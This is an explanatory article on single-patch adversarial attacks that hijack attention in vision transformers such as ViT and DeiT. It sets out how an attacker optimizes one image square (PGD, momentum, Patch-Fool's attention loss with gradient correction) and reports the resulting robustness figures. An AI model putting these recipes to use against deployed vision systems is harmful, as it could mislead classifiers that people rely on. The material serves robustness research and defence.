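# Attention-hijacking attacks that perturb a single image token in vision transformers

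## How a vision transformer reads an image, and what a one-token attack may change

A vision transformer is a neural network that cuts an image into small squares, turns each square into a vector (a token), and lets the tokens exchange information through a mechanism called attention. An attention-hijacking attack changes the pixels of one square so that the other tokens draw heavily on that square instead of the object in the picture, and the classifier then names the wrong object. At the standard image size, the square covers about 0.5% of the picture.

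In *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021) show that on a clean photograph of a dog, the model's attention falls on the dog's head. When they damaged squares of their example photographs with ordinary image corruption, the model gave those squares little attention and still got the label right. When they filled squares with optimized pixels instead, the attention moved to those squares, and the model classified the three photographs as a dragonfly, an axolotl and a lampshade. These are only three examples, but over many images, a single optimized square made a small vision transformer misclassify 61.5% of those it had classified correctly before.

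### From pixels to tokens

The vision transformer design comes from *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* by Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020). They took the transformer, a network built for text, and fed it squares of an image in place of words. The input is usually 224×224 pixels and the squares are usually 16×16. Since 224/16 = 14, the image yields 14 × 14 = 196 squares, each with 0.51% of the pixels. Some models take images of 384×384 pixels with squares of the same size, which gives 24 × 24 = 576 squares. Each square then holds as many pixels as before but makes up only 0.17% of the image.

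A square contains 16 × 16 pixels with three colour values each, or 768 numbers. The model multiplies these by a learned matrix to get a vector of fixed length, then adds a second learned vector that encodes the square's position in the image. The sum is the token. (Attention ignores order, so without the position vector the model could not distinguish a picture from a copy with its squares shuffled.) A one-token attacker sets only the 768 numbers, so the position vector stays the same, as do the other 195 image tokens when they enter the first layer.

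### One attention head, step by step

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the form of attention that vision transformers use, scaled dot-product attention, for machine translation. A single unit of it, a head, works like this:

1. The head multiplies each token by three learned matrices, which gives three shorter vectors per token: a query, a key and a value. The query and the keys decide where information comes from. The value is the information itself.
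2. For every pair of tokens i and j, the head takes the dot product of the query of i and the key of j and divides it by √d, where d is the length of these vectors. This is the attention logit: B_ij = q_i · k_j / √d.
3. The softmax function turns the logits of each query into positive weights that sum to 1: A_ij = exp(B_ij) / Σ_m exp(B_im). This is the attention weight, and "token i attends to token j" means that A_ij is large.
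4. The head's output for token i is the weighted sum of all values: o_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j.

In matrix form, with all queries, keys and values stacked into Q, K and V, the four steps become

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V.

The model divides each query-key dot product by √d to help training. If the components of a query and a key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d, so for d = 64 typical values range from about −8 to 8. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that such large values push the softmax into a region where its gradients almost vanish, so they scaled the values down.

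Two properties of the softmax matter for the attack. The weights of each query sum to 1, so whatever one key gains, the others lose. The softmax also exponentiates the logits, so a key whose logit is a few units above the rest gets far more attention. With 197 tokens (the 196 squares plus one extra token, explained below) and equal logits, each key gets about 0.5% of the attention. Raising one logit by 5 gives that key 43%, and raising it by 10 gives it 99%, leaving about 1% for the other 196 tokens combined.

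### Heads, layers and the class token

A model runs several heads in parallel, each with its own three matrices. It joins their outputs end to end and mixes them with another learned matrix. A small feed-forward network then processes each token separately. Attention and the feed-forward network together make up a layer. The standard ViT-Base has 12 layers, each with 12 heads that use vectors of length 64.

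Around both parts of the layer runs a residual connection, which adds the input of the part back to its output. If z stands for the tokens that enter a layer, MSA for the attention heads together, MLP for the feed-forward network and LN for a normalization that rescales each token, then

z′ = MSA(LN(z)) + z
z_next = MLP(LN(z′)) + z′

Attention adds information to a token without overwriting it. Even a token that attends only to the attacked square in one layer still carries its own content into the next, so hijacking one head in one layer does not necessarily change the label.

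The layout also determines how the damage can spread. Tokens mix only in attention, since the feed-forward network and the normalization handle each token separately. The attacked square can therefore affect the rest of the image only through attention. It can pass on a harmful value at its ordinary weight, or it can raise the weight that other tokens give it, which is attention hijacking. Its effect can reach distant squares even in the lowest layers, where Dosovitskiy and colleagues found heads that attend to most of the image.

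The extra token in the count of 197 is the class token. It starts as a learned vector with no image content and passes through all layers with the other tokens, taking in information from them. The classifier uses only the class token's final vector, so an attack can change the answer only by changing that token, directly or through other tokens. *STRAP-ViT* (Chattopadhyay, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), a recent defence paper, also describes patch attacks on these models as steering the class token by inflating the attention that goes to the patch's own token.

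### The models

Four names recur in the experiments. ViT is the original vision transformer of Dosovitskiy and colleagues, which needed very large training sets to do well. DeiT comes from Touvron, Cord and colleagues (2020), in *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention*. They kept the architecture and changed the training so that ImageNet, a standard collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, was enough. The DeiT models differ in width and number of heads but all have 12 layers:

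| Model | Token length | Heads | Parameters | Accuracy on clean ImageNet images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Ti (tiny) | 192 | 3 | 5 million | 72.2% |
| DeiT-S (small) | 384 | 6 | 22 million | 79.8% |
| DeiT-B (base) | 768 | 12 | 86 million | 81.8% |

Studies usually compare vision transformers with ResNet, a family of convolutional networks. A convolution combines only a small neighbourhood at a time, so information from one corner of the image needs many layers to reach the opposite corner. Touvron and colleagues present DeiT-S and DeiT-Ti as counterparts of ResNet-50 and ResNet-18, and most comparisons use these pairs.

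DETR is an object detector that draws boxes around objects and labels them. It first runs a ResNet and feeds the resulting grid of features to a transformer, so each token stands for one cell of that grid rather than a 16×16 square of raw pixels. It also has no class token. For both reasons, results on DETR should be read separately.

### What the attacker may change

The attacks assume a white-box attacker, who has the model's weights and can read its intermediate results. This is a strong assumption but not an unusual one, since trained ViT and DeiT models are public. White-box access also makes attacks much more effective. In tests by Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022) in *Give Me Your Attention*, the paper that introduced the Attention-Fool attack, ViT-B still classified 49.8% of the images correctly under a random search that used no gradients. A plain gradient-based attack on the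 same square reduced that to 13.5%.

The attacker may put any pixel values into one square. The change doesn't have to be invisible, and in practice it is a visible patch of coloured noise. In their paper on the *Patch-Fool* attack, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) compare such a square to the damage a faulty sensor or lens might cause in one spot. Much of the attack's success depends on allowing visible changes. For DeiT-tiny, Gu and colleagues report that one unrestricted square fools the model on 63.3% of images, compared with 11.2% when the change has to be imperceptible.

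Papers differ on where to put the square. Lovisotto and colleagues fix the position in advance, usually in the top left corner, where the patch has the advantage of rarely covering the object. Fu and colleagues choose the square by the attention it receives in the clean image.

In nearly all of these experiments, the patch lines up exactly with the model's grid. A 16×16 patch that lies across grid lines touches up to four squares and controls none of them fully. When Gu and colleagues placed the patch at a random position, the share of images on which DeiT-small failed fell from 61.5% to 47.9%. Patches are even more sensitive to being moved after they have been optimized. Those optimized for DeiT-tiny still succeeded 28 to 29% of the time after a shift of exactly 16 pixels across or down, which puts them on a neighbouring square, but only 2 to 3% of the time after a shift of a single pixel.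 An attacker using a physical sticker cannot count on aligning it that precisely in a camera's image.

The attacker also makes a new one-token patch for each image. The better-known universal patch is instead a single printed pattern that someone can stick on an object. To make one, the attacker optimizes the pattern over many images, sizes, angles and positions so that it works on average. Chattopadhyay and colleagues use this kind of threat model. Their patch may cover up to about 5% of the image, or roughly ten squares, and must work on different images and models. A one-token patch only has to work on one image, in one place, against one model. Gu and colleagues found that their patches hardly transfer to other images or models. They left universal patches out of their study because universal patches the size of one square have very low fooling rates.

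A high success rate for one-token attacks means that the architecture lets a tiny region determine the model's output when an attacker tunes that region to the image, but not that a sticker of the same size would fool a deployed camera.

### How the attacker finds the pixels

The attacker wants the model to output a wrong label, but small pixel changes usually don't affect whether the label is correct, so correctness is a poor guide for the search. The attacker therefore increases a smooth substitute, the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the true class. Attention-hijacking attacks add a term to this loss that grows when other tokens attend to the attacked token.

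The standard search method is projected gradient descent (PGD); the attacker in fact climbs, because the aim is a higher loss. It starts from random noise in the square. The attacker runs the image through the model, computes the loss, and traces it back to get the gradient g, which gives for each of the 768 numbers the direction of change that raises the loss. Then comes the update

p ← clip(p + α · sign(g)),

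where p is the patch, α the step size, and "clip" pulls any value outside the permitted range from 0 to 1 back to the edge. Only the sign of the gradient counts, so every number moves by the same amount up or down. Then the attacker repeats. Lovisotto and colleagues use 250 steps that start at 8/255 and shrink over time; Gu and colleagues use 10,000 steps of 2/255. Where the attack works at all it often works early: Gu and colleagues needed on average 65 steps for DeiT-tiny and 294 for DeiT-small.

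A common refinement is momentum. The attacker keeps a running average of past gradients, each scaled to length 1, and follows the average:

m ← βm + (1 − β) · g/‖g‖,

with β typically 0.9. This smooths out steps that would otherwise jump back and forth. It sounds like a detail, but with the same loss, the same square and the same 250 steps, adding momentum cut the share of images that DeiT-T classified correctly from 19.8% to 1.5%. A model that survives an attack may only have met a weak optimizer, and every measured robustness is an upper bound on the true one.

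### Two measures of success

Robust accuracy is the percentage of all test images that the model still classifies correctly under attack, so a lower value means a stronger attack. Fu and colleagues and Lovisotto and colleagues both report it. It also reflects the model's ordinary errors, because images that the model gets wrong without any attack are counted as wrong. Accuracy without an attack is about 72% for DeiT-Ti and about 82% for DeiT-B, and the attack can only lower it.

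Gu and colleagues use fooling rate, which excludes images that were misclassified before the attack. They collect P images that both models in a comparison classify correctly, attack them, count the Q images that a model now misclassifies, and report Q/P. A higher value means a stronger attack.

Fooling rates and robust accuracies are safe to compare within one paper, where the set-up stays fixed, but not between papers. If DeiT-S is right on 79.8% of clean images and the attack fools it on 61.5% of those, its robust accuracy should be about 31%. Fu and colleagues measured 7.4% for the same architecture, with one randomly chosen square and only the cross-entropy loss. Both numbers could be right because the set-ups differed. Gu and colleagues trained their own DeiT-small, while Fu and colleagues used the published weights. The two groups also updated the pixels by different rules and drew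 different test images. In addition, the set P contains only images that a ResNet also gets right, which are probably easier to classify and harder to attack.

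## A simplified attention layer in which one token captures every query

A trained vision transformer is too complicated to show directly why one token can draw the attention of all the others, so Lovisotto and colleagues started with an attention layer simple enough to analyse by hand. It has a single head, no classifier, and random vectors in place of an image. They measured how far an attacker has to move one token before nearly every query attends to it, and which properties of the layer shorten that distance.

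### The lead that one key needs

Suppose a query gives the same logit to N keys, and a logit higher by Δ to one further key. That key's attention weight is

A = e^Δ / (e^Δ + N),

so to reach a given weight A it needs a lead of

Δ = ln N + ln(A / (1 − A)).

With 197 tokens, N is 196. The key gets half of the query's attention at a lead of ln 196 = 5.28, since the second term is zero at A = 1/2. Raising its share to 99% takes another ln 99 = 4.60, for a total lead of 9.87.

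For one key to get 99% of the attention, the highest and lowest logits must differ by at least 9.87, even if the other keys have unequal logits. *Learning Less Is More* (2026), a paper on training language models, gives a short proof. The other 196 keys share the remaining 1%, so at least one of them gets no more than 1/196 of that 1%. The difference between two keys' logits is the natural log of the ratio of their attention weights, which is at least 9.87 for this key and the one that gets 99%.

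Extra tokens give little protection. In a 384×384 image, each key has 576 rivals, and its logit must exceed theirs by 10.95 to capture 99% of the attention. Tripling the number of rivals raises the required lead by about 1.1. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) does prove that if all logits stay within fixed bounds, every attention weight shrinks in proportion to 1/n as the number of tokens n grows. But at ordinary image sizes, those bounds would rule out a weight of 99% only if they were less than about ten units apart.

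### The layer and the attack

Each token x_j in the simplified layer is a list of d random numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. The inputs are "centred" when μ is zero, because the tokens then scatter around the origin. A larger μ adds the same offset to every token.

In place of learned matrices, the head uses a single number w, with opposite signs for queries and keys:

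q_i = −w · x_i and k_j = w · x_j.

Because of the opposite signs, queries and keys point away from each other whenever the tokens share an offset. Before the attack, the average logit is −√d · w² · μ² for every key, so no key has an advantage on average.

The attacker controls only the token x_0 and may change each of its entries by at most ε. This limit applies to the token itself because the layer has no pixels. For positive μ, Lovisotto and colleagues subtract ε from every entry, which moves the token's key from the middle of the keys straight towards the middle of the queries. The attacker doesn't need gradients for this, so the test doesn't measure how hard a good attack is to find. The attack succeeds when the attacked token receives a weight of at least 0.99 from more than 95% of the queries.

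Lovisotto and colleagues recorded the smallest ε at which the attack succeeded for w between 1 and 10, d between 4 and 128, and μ = 0.5, 1 and 5. A smaller ε was enough when the weights were larger, the vectors had more dimensions, or the inputs were less centred.

### What the attacker gains from a given ε

A short calculation accounts for most of this. Subtracting ε from every entry of x_0 lowers every entry of its key by wε. For query i, the logit of the attacked key then changes by

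(−w · x_i) · (−wε · **1**) / √d = w² · ε · S_i / √d,

where **1** is a vector of ones and S_i is the sum of the d entries of x_i. On average S_i is dμ, so the average gain is

√d · w² · μ · ε.

This formula is not in the paper, but it follows from the set-up if one ignores the random differences between tokens and treats all keys as equal before the attack.

Take d = 64, the length that ViT-Base uses in each head, with w = 1, μ = 1 and 197 tokens. The average logit before the attack is −8, and the gain is 8ε. The attacker needs 9.87, so ε has to be 9.87/8 = 1.23. The entries of the attacked token then average −0.23 instead of 1, its logit rises from −8 to 1.87, and its attention weight goes from 0.5% to 99%. Changing one setting at a time gives:

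| Setting | ε needed, ignoring random spread |
|---|---|
| d = 64, w = 1, μ = 1 | 1.23 |
| w raised to 2 | 0.31 |
| d lowered to 4 | 4.94 |
| μ lowered to 0.5 | 2.47 |
| μ raised to 5 | 0.25 |

The weight scale w has the strongest effect because it multiplies both the query and the key, so doubling w cuts the required ε to a quarter.

The attack's effect grows with the dimension d, even though attention divides every dot product by √d. That division offsets the growth in dot products between random vectors, where the d products largely cancel. The attacker's contributions mostly have the same sign, so their sum grows like d, and dividing by √d still leaves a factor of √d. For a change of the same size per entry, the effect is therefore four times as large with 64 dimensions as with 4.

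The offset μ matters because the attacker uses the same perturbation against every query. This perturbation raises a query's logit only if that query's token has a positive sum S_i, and μ makes these sums positive.

### Where the formula is too generous

The random differences make the attack harder than the formula suggests. In the example, one query's logits for the 196 rivals have a standard deviation of about 1.4, so some rivals start with a lead. The attack also has to work for 95% of the queries, including many for which the gain is below average. A rough estimate that allows for both raises the required ε from 1.23 to about 1.8. The lead that a key needs still grows like ln N when the rivals' logits are random, according to a lemma in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025).

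The formula greatly underestimates the required ε when the weights are large. For w = 10 it gives ε = 0.012, far below the scale of roughly 0.1 to 10 on which Lovisotto and colleagues plot their results. It fails because w² multiplies the rival keys' logits as well, just as a lower softmax temperature would. The attacked key's logit must exceed that of the rival that best matches the query, and that rival's lead also grows with w². Larger weights turn a small lead into nearly all of the attention, but they don't help the attacked key gain that lead. By a similar rough estimate, the required ε in the example levels off near 0.8, however large w becomes.

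### Why one key can approach every query at once

Lovisotto and colleagues explain the effect of the offset geometrically. In each coordinate, the queries average −wμ and the keys average wμ, a gap of 2wμ, and both groups have a standard deviation of w. Raising μ therefore moves the groups apart without widening them, while raising w increases the gap and the widths by the same factor, which leaves the groups as distinct as before. To check this, the researchers computed the silhouette score, which compares how close points lie to their own group and to the other group, and found that it rose with μ.

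Once the queries and keys form distinct groups, all queries lie in roughly the same direction from any key, so moving a key in that direction brings it closer to all of them. If queries and keys are mixed together, moving a key towards some queries moves it away from others.

The sums S_i have mean dμ and standard deviation √d. With d = 64 and μ = 1, the mean is 64 and the standard deviation is 8, so a negative sum practically never occurs and every query shifts attention towards the attacked key. With μ = 0.1, only about 79% of the sums are positive. The other 21% of queries give the key a lower logit the further it moves, so this attack misses the 95% target at any ε. With μ = 0, the attack raises the key's logit for half of the queries and lowers it for the rest.

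The attack needs a direction that the queries share, and the distance between queries and keys is more a sign of the weakness than its cause. Adding the same vector c to every key changes all of a query's logits by the same amount, q_i · c / √d, which the softmax cancels. All the keys could therefore be shifted onto the queries without changing the attention weights or the attacker's gain. *AttentionViz* (2023), a visualization tool for language and vision transformers, shifts the keys in this way until the centres of the two groups coincide, which makes the groups overlap more. In the simplified layer, μ produces both the shared direction and the distance, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

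### Do trained networks meet the conditions?

Lovisotto and colleagues expect that they do, and they go through the three conditions. Dimension is the easiest to check. The heads of ViT-Base and all three DeiT models use vectors of length 64, towards the upper end of the range in the experiment. Because all four models share this length, dimension can't explain why some resist attacks better than others.

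The inputs to attention are usually not centred either. The normalization step before attention ends by scaling each feature and adding a learned number that is the same for every token, which gives all tokens a common offset. Many implementations also add one learned vector to all queries and another to all keys, which Lovisotto and colleagues count as a further source of separation. Shifting all keys by the same vector leaves the attention weights unchanged, so only the vector added to the queries can affect them.

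Normalization also limits the attacker in a way the simplified layer leaves out. It rescales the attacked token before the head computes a key, so the attacker can change the token's direction but can't make it arbitrarily long.

The product W_Q W_Kᵀ of the query and key weight matrices determines the logit of any pair of tokens. Lovisotto and colleagues computed its largest singular value, which is the greatest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. In the simplified layer, this value is exactly w².

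| Layer | ViT-B and DeiT-B, random weights | ViT-B, trained | DeiT-B, trained | DETR encoder, random weights | DETR encoder, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 60.96 | 175.28 | 1.27 | 7.93 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 22.67 | 65.86 | 1.29 | 10.61 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 11.76 | 54.19 | 1.25 | 15.35 |
| 4 | 0.79 | 5.88 | 44.95 | 1.27 | 45.26 |
| 5 | 0.79 | 4.91 | 29.36 | 1.28 | 49.82 |
| 6 | 1.21 | 4.83 | 28.72 | 1.26 | 29.30 |

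Training raises the value in every layer. In layer 1, it rises from 0.80 to 60.96 in ViT-B and to 175.28 in DeiT-B, which would correspond to w rising from 0.9 to 7.8 and 13.2 in the simplified layer. This conversion overstates the attacker's advantage, because the matrix in the simplified layer stretches every direction by w², whereas the table gives only the largest stretch of a trained matrix. An attacker benefits from that stretch only if changing the pixels can move the key in that direction and the queries have a component along it.

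The values in the table also don't predict which model is easier to attack. DeiT-B's value is 2.9 to 7.6 times ViT-B's in all six layers, but DeiT-B classifies 13.1% of images correctly under the strongest version of the real attack, compared with 0.1% for ViT-B.

A theorem in *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse* (2023) helps explain why. It gives a lower bound on attention entropy, which is high when a query spreads its attention evenly and low when one key gets nearly all of it. The bound falls as the largest singular value grows, but it also depends on the size of the inputs. A large singular value therefore allows concentrated attention but does not guarantee it, and two models with the same value can behave differently. Large values are still a reasonable target for a defence. *SpecFormer* (2024) penalises the largest singular values of the query,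 key and value matrices in the training loss, to limit how much each layer can amplify a change in the input.

There are only partial answers to why training produces such large values. *QUEST* (2026), which proposes a different attention formula, describes a feedback loop. When information from a token reduces the training loss, the token's key and the queries that draw on it grow longer, which makes the logits larger. *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (Varre, Rofin and Flammarion, 2026) analyses a model reduced to a value matrix and one list of attention logits, both learned. Starting from equal attention weights, training on a classification loss moved all the attention to one position, although many solutions with evenly spread attention existed. The model has no queries or keys, so it can't explain the numbers in the table, but the result suggests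 that lopsided attention can arise even when the task doesn't require it.

### Evidence from trained language models

Large singular values are indirect evidence, since they don't show whether the queries share a direction. In *Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs*, Wertheimer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined the queries and keys themselves in three language models, Llama3-8B, Gemma-7B and OLMo-7B. They found that queries form one tight cluster and keys another, on roughly opposite sides of the origin, so most of their dot products are slightly negative. But the first token's key lies unusually close to the origin, so its dot product with any query is close to zero. Since that is higher than most of the other dot products, the first token gets most of the attention by default. Researchers call such a token an attention sink.

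The simplified layer behaves the same way. In the worked example, an attacker who moves the token by ε = 1 brings its key near the origin. Its average logit is then 0 while the rivals stay at −8, and by the formula a lead of 8 already gives it 94% of the attention. The attacked key doesn't have to reach the queries, as long as its logit is far enough above those of the other keys.

Not every head has this geometry. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) separates heads with an attention sink from heads without one. Queries lie closer to the sink's key than to the ordinary keys in heads with a sink, while in the other heads they align with the ordinary keys and attention follows the content of the tokens. If vision transformers vary in the same way, some heads should be much easier to capture than others.

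*Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (Zhang, Martin and colleagues, October 2026) describes the closest thing to the simplified experiment in a trained network. The researchers used four vision-language models, which are language models that take image tokens alongside text. In each model, they picked eight image tokens at random and replaced their keys with the key of the text token that serves as the attention sink. Those eight tokens then took 91% to 97% of the attention that went to the image, compared with at most 9% when the replacement was a random key of the same length. So trained networks can have a direction that attracts nearly all queries, and a key's length isn't enough without it. A real one-token attack is harder because the attacker can't write keys directly into the model, as the researchers did, and has to produce a suitable key by choosing 768 pixel values.

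The same study also suggests that a token can receive a lot of attention without having much influence. Even without an attack, some image tokens in the four models act as sinks, and these tokens held between 24% and 76% of the attention within the image. When Zhang and colleagues edited the keys to remove the sinks, accuracy changed by at most three percentage points, because the sinks had passed on almost no information. In the simplified layer of Lovisotto and colleagues, an attack succeeds once the attention weights are high enough, whatever value the token passes on. To change a classifier's answer, the attacked token also needs a value that pushes the class token towards a wrong class.

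## Patch-Fool: rewarding the attention that one square receives

Patch-Fool, an attack by Fu and colleagues, raises the classification loss and uses a separate attention term to raise the attention weights that the attacked square receives. Fu and colleagues also ran the attack on DeiT-B without the attention term and found that the term lowered robust accuracy by only about three percentage points.

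### Choosing the square

The attacker first runs the clean image through the model and adds up the attention weights that each token j receives in one layer:

s_j = Σ_h Σ_i A_ij^(h),

where h runs over the heads and i over the queries. The square with the highest score becomes the patch. With the 12 heads of DeiT-B, a token that gets an equal share of the attention scores 12. Fu and colleagues take the scores from layer 5, because tokens in later layers have mixed with too many others to stand clearly for their own squares.

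### Optimizing the pixels

The attacker then looks for pixels that maximize

J = J_CE + α · Σ_l J_ATTN^(l), with J_ATTN^(l) = Σ_h Σ_i A_ip^(l,h).

J_CE is the cross-entropy loss. J_ATTN^(l) is the same score as before, computed on the attacked image for the attacked token p in layer l, and the sum runs over all layers. α scales the attention term, and Fu and colleagues set it to 0.002. They reward the attention weights after the softmax, whereas Lovisotto and colleagues reward the logits before it.

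Under the published formula, the attention term can easily exceed the classification loss despite the small α, because α multiplies a sum over 12 layers, 12 heads and 197 queries in DeiT-B. If all tokens get equal attention, the sum is 144 and the attention term is 0.29. If every query in every head gave all its attention to the attacked token, the sum would be 28,368 and the term 57. The cross-entropy loss is 6.9 when the model gives the true class a probability of one in a thousand.

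This matters when the two goals require different pixel changes. The same 768 numbers determine both the token's key and its value, so pixels that make the key attract attention may give the token a harmless value, or one that supports the true class if the square covers part of the object.

In *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020) call two gradients conflicting when the angle between them is more than 90 degrees, so that a small step along one makes the other objective worse. The sum of two conflicting gradients can still be the best compromise, so they don't consider conflict harmful by itself. They expect harm when one gradient is also much longer than the other and the loss surface is strongly curved. An optimization step then improves the dominant objective less than estimated and damages the other more.

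Their remedy, PCGrad, removes the part of a gradient that works against the other objective. Fu and colleagues apply it to the attention gradient g_l of each layer. If g_l conflicts with the cross-entropy gradient g_CE, they replace it with

g_l − (g_l · g_CE / ‖g_CE‖²) · g_CE.

In two dimensions, suppose the cross-entropy gradient is (1, 0) and the attention gradient, already multiplied by α, is (−3, 4). Their sum is (−2, 4). A step in that direction increases attention but lowers the cross-entropy loss, which helps the model classify correctly. The correction changes the attention gradient to (0, 4), so the sum becomes (1, 4), and a step in that direction increases both attention and the loss.

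Yu and colleagues correct both gradients, while Fu and colleagues leave the cross-entropy gradient unchanged. If the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, correcting both leaves nothing, and the search stops. In Patch-Fool the cross-entropy gradient remains, so the search continues towards a wrong answer. This protection isn't perfect, because Fu and colleagues pass the result to Adam, an optimizer that rescales the step for each pixel value separately and can therefore change the step's direction.

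### What each ingredient adds

Fu and colleagues drew 2,500 random images from the ImageNet validation set and ran each attack for 250 steps, with a step size that started at 0.2 and shrank by 5% every ten steps. Their results for DeiT-B with one attacked square allow a fairly clean separation of the ingredients:

| Choice of square | Objective | Robust accuracy of DeiT-B |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 81.90% |
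| Random | Cross-entropy | 24.76% |
| Most attention in layer 5 | Cross-entropy | 22.12% |
| Most attention in layer 5 | Cross-entropy plus attention, with correction | 18.95% |
| Most attention in layer 5 | Cross-entropy plus attention, simply added | 63.46% |

An attacker who picks a square at random and ignores attention lowers accuracy by 57 points. Choosing the square by attention lowers it another 2.6 points, and adding the corrected attention term lowers it another 3.2. An ordinary patch attack therefore causes about nine tenths of the total drop.

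The attention term probably does strengthen the attack. With it, the attack fools about 79 more images, or one in seven of those that survived without it, which is a larger difference than random sampling of the images would normally produce. With two attacked squares, the term lowers robust accuracy from 1.32% to 1.00%, and with four there is no room for improvement.

Simply adding the losses works far worse than leaving attention out, which Fu and colleagues attribute to poor convergence. The plain sum may have failed mainly because α was too large for it, so the two goals may not be badly at odds, and PCGrad may not be the only way to reconcile them. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (2022) proves that PCGrad amounts to changing the weights of the losses from step to step. In Patch-Fool this follows from the formula, because the correction adds a positive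 multiple of g_CE to the attention gradient. The corrected update therefore equals the plain sum with a larger weight on cross-entropy. Fu and colleagues report only one value of α. At α = 0 the plain sum is just the cross-entropy attack, which leaves 22.12%, so a small enough α should close most of the gap.

Fu and colleagues did not report how much attention the square received in the runs that produced the 63.46% figure, which limits what we can learn from it about hijacking. If the square received a lot of attention, the result would show that captured attention can be nearly harmless, but if it received little, the search failed at both goals.

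Fu and colleagues published this comparison of objectives only for DeiT-B. For the smaller models, their later tables list 4.01% for DeiT-Ti and 6.25% for DeiT-S under the standard, unrestricted Patch-Fool. Both figures match, to the second decimal, those they report for the attack with cross-entropy alone. They probably left the attention term out of both, and their released code has an option to run the attack on cross-entropy only. The best-known Patch-Fool numbers for small models may therefore come from attacks that did not reward attention.

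Results for DeiT-B may also not carry over to other vision transformers. Cools, Maathuis and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers*, applied patch attacks developed for convolutional networks to four vision transformers fine-tuned to recognize whether an image shows a person. All four are base-sized models with 16-pixel squares, yet the success rate ranged from 40.04% to 99.97%, though these weren't one-token attacks.

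### Almost any square will do

On DeiT-S, a random square leaves 7.41% of the images correctly classified, compared with 6.25% for the most-attended square. On DeiT-Ti the figures are 5.21% and 4.01%. Fu and colleagues also chose squares by saliency, the average size of the loss gradient over a square's pixels. On DeiT-S this was less effective than choosing at random, leaving 11.70% of the images correctly classified. On ResNet-50, however, choosing by saliency instead of at random lowers robust accuracy from 31.57% to 24.00%.

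So an attacker of a DeiT model doesn't need a square that the model already attends to. This fits the idea that a square's influence comes from optimizing its pixels, but it doesn't show whether the optimization works through a higher attention weight or a more harmful value vector.

The choice of square may matter more on some images than on others. *PatchGuard* (2025), a paper on image anomaly detection, argues that a model is easier to attack when its attention rests on few tokens. On brain scans, for example, ViT-Base was less vulnerable when its last-layer attention was spread widely. If the same is true of photographs, the most-attended square could be a much better target when attention is concentrated. Fu and colleagues report only averages over all images.

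### Does cross-entropy alone hijack attention?

Hijacking may still be important even though the attention term adds only a small gain. The cross-entropy loss also depends on the attention weights, so an attacker who maximizes only that loss can still produce pixels that capture attention. Gu and colleagues saw attention move to the attacked square even though, as Lovisotto and colleagues point out, they used a conventional patch attack. If that happens on most images, a separate reward for attention would add little.

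The same result would appear if most of the damage came through the value, with attention weights close to normal. It could even appear if hijacking were very powerful but Patch-Fool's attention term were a poor way to achieve it. The robust accuracies can't distinguish these cases. Chattopadhyay and colleagues may well be right that inflated attention is the mechanism behind patch attacks on vision transformers, but Patch-Fool's ablation doesn't establish it.

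Fu and colleagues give more direct evidence in a figure of attention maps from the intermediate layers of DeiT-S. The maps show how much attention the centre square of the picture gives to every other square, averaged over the heads. The figure includes maps for the clean image, the image under Patch-Fool, and the image after 20 steps of PGD that changed every pixel by at most 0.003, less than one brightness level out of 255. The PGD maps look much like the clean ones in all layers, while the Patch-Fool maps differ clearly.

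At the same strength, the PGD attack cut DeiT-S's accuracy from 79.53% to 11.40%. If the example is representative, a vision transformer can therefore fail on most images without much visible change in where it attends, so a wrong answer alone is not evidence of hijacking. The figure shows that Patch-Fool redirects attention, but only for one query. It also has no map for the attack without the attention term, which would show whether cross-entropy alone has the same effect.

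In another test, Fu and colleagues optimized the change for the centre square of each of 128 images and then applied it to each of the other squares. It did noticeable damage on neighbouring squares but little on distant ones. This result may not count against the idea that a patch can attract queries wherever it lies, because they moved the change and not the finished pixels. On a square with different content, the same change produces a different patch, and the position vector also differs.

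### Weak and thinly spread changes

Full Patch-Fool can replace all 256 pixels of a square with any colours. Fu and colleagues tested two restricted variants to find out how much of that freedom the attacker needs.

Sparse Patch-Fool limits the number of pixels. The attacker gives every pixel a score, changes only the k pixels with the highest scores, and optimizes the scores together with the colours. With all changed pixels inside one square, the results for DeiT-S and ResNet-50 were:

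| Changed pixels, share of the image | Approximate share of the square | DeiT-S | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 10% | 68.99% | 57.01% |
| 0.10% | 20% | 59.74% | 48.96% |
| 0.30% | 59% | 26.84% | 30.69% |
| 0.40% | 78% | 16.63% | 26.52% |
| 0.50% | 98% | 7.89% | 24.00% |

Mild Patch-Fool lets the attacker change the whole square but limits the strength. One version caps the change to each colour value, and the other caps the length of the whole change as a vector. With a cap on each colour value, again for one square:

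| Largest change per colour value | DeiT-S | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 66.83% | 51.16% |
| 16/255 | 60.62% | 43.71% |
| 32/255 | 45.83% | 35.18% |
| 64/255 | 30.77% | 29.17% |
| 128/255 | 14.50% | 24.64% |
| No limit | 6.25% | 24.00% |

In both tables, DeiT-S starts out more robust but becomes less robust as the attack gets stronger. The order flips when the attack can change somewhere between 20% and 59% of the square's pixels, or can shift pixel values by between a quarter and half of the colour range. Capping the length of the change gives the same pattern. With four attacked squares, the order flips at a lower strength, between 16/255 and 32/255.

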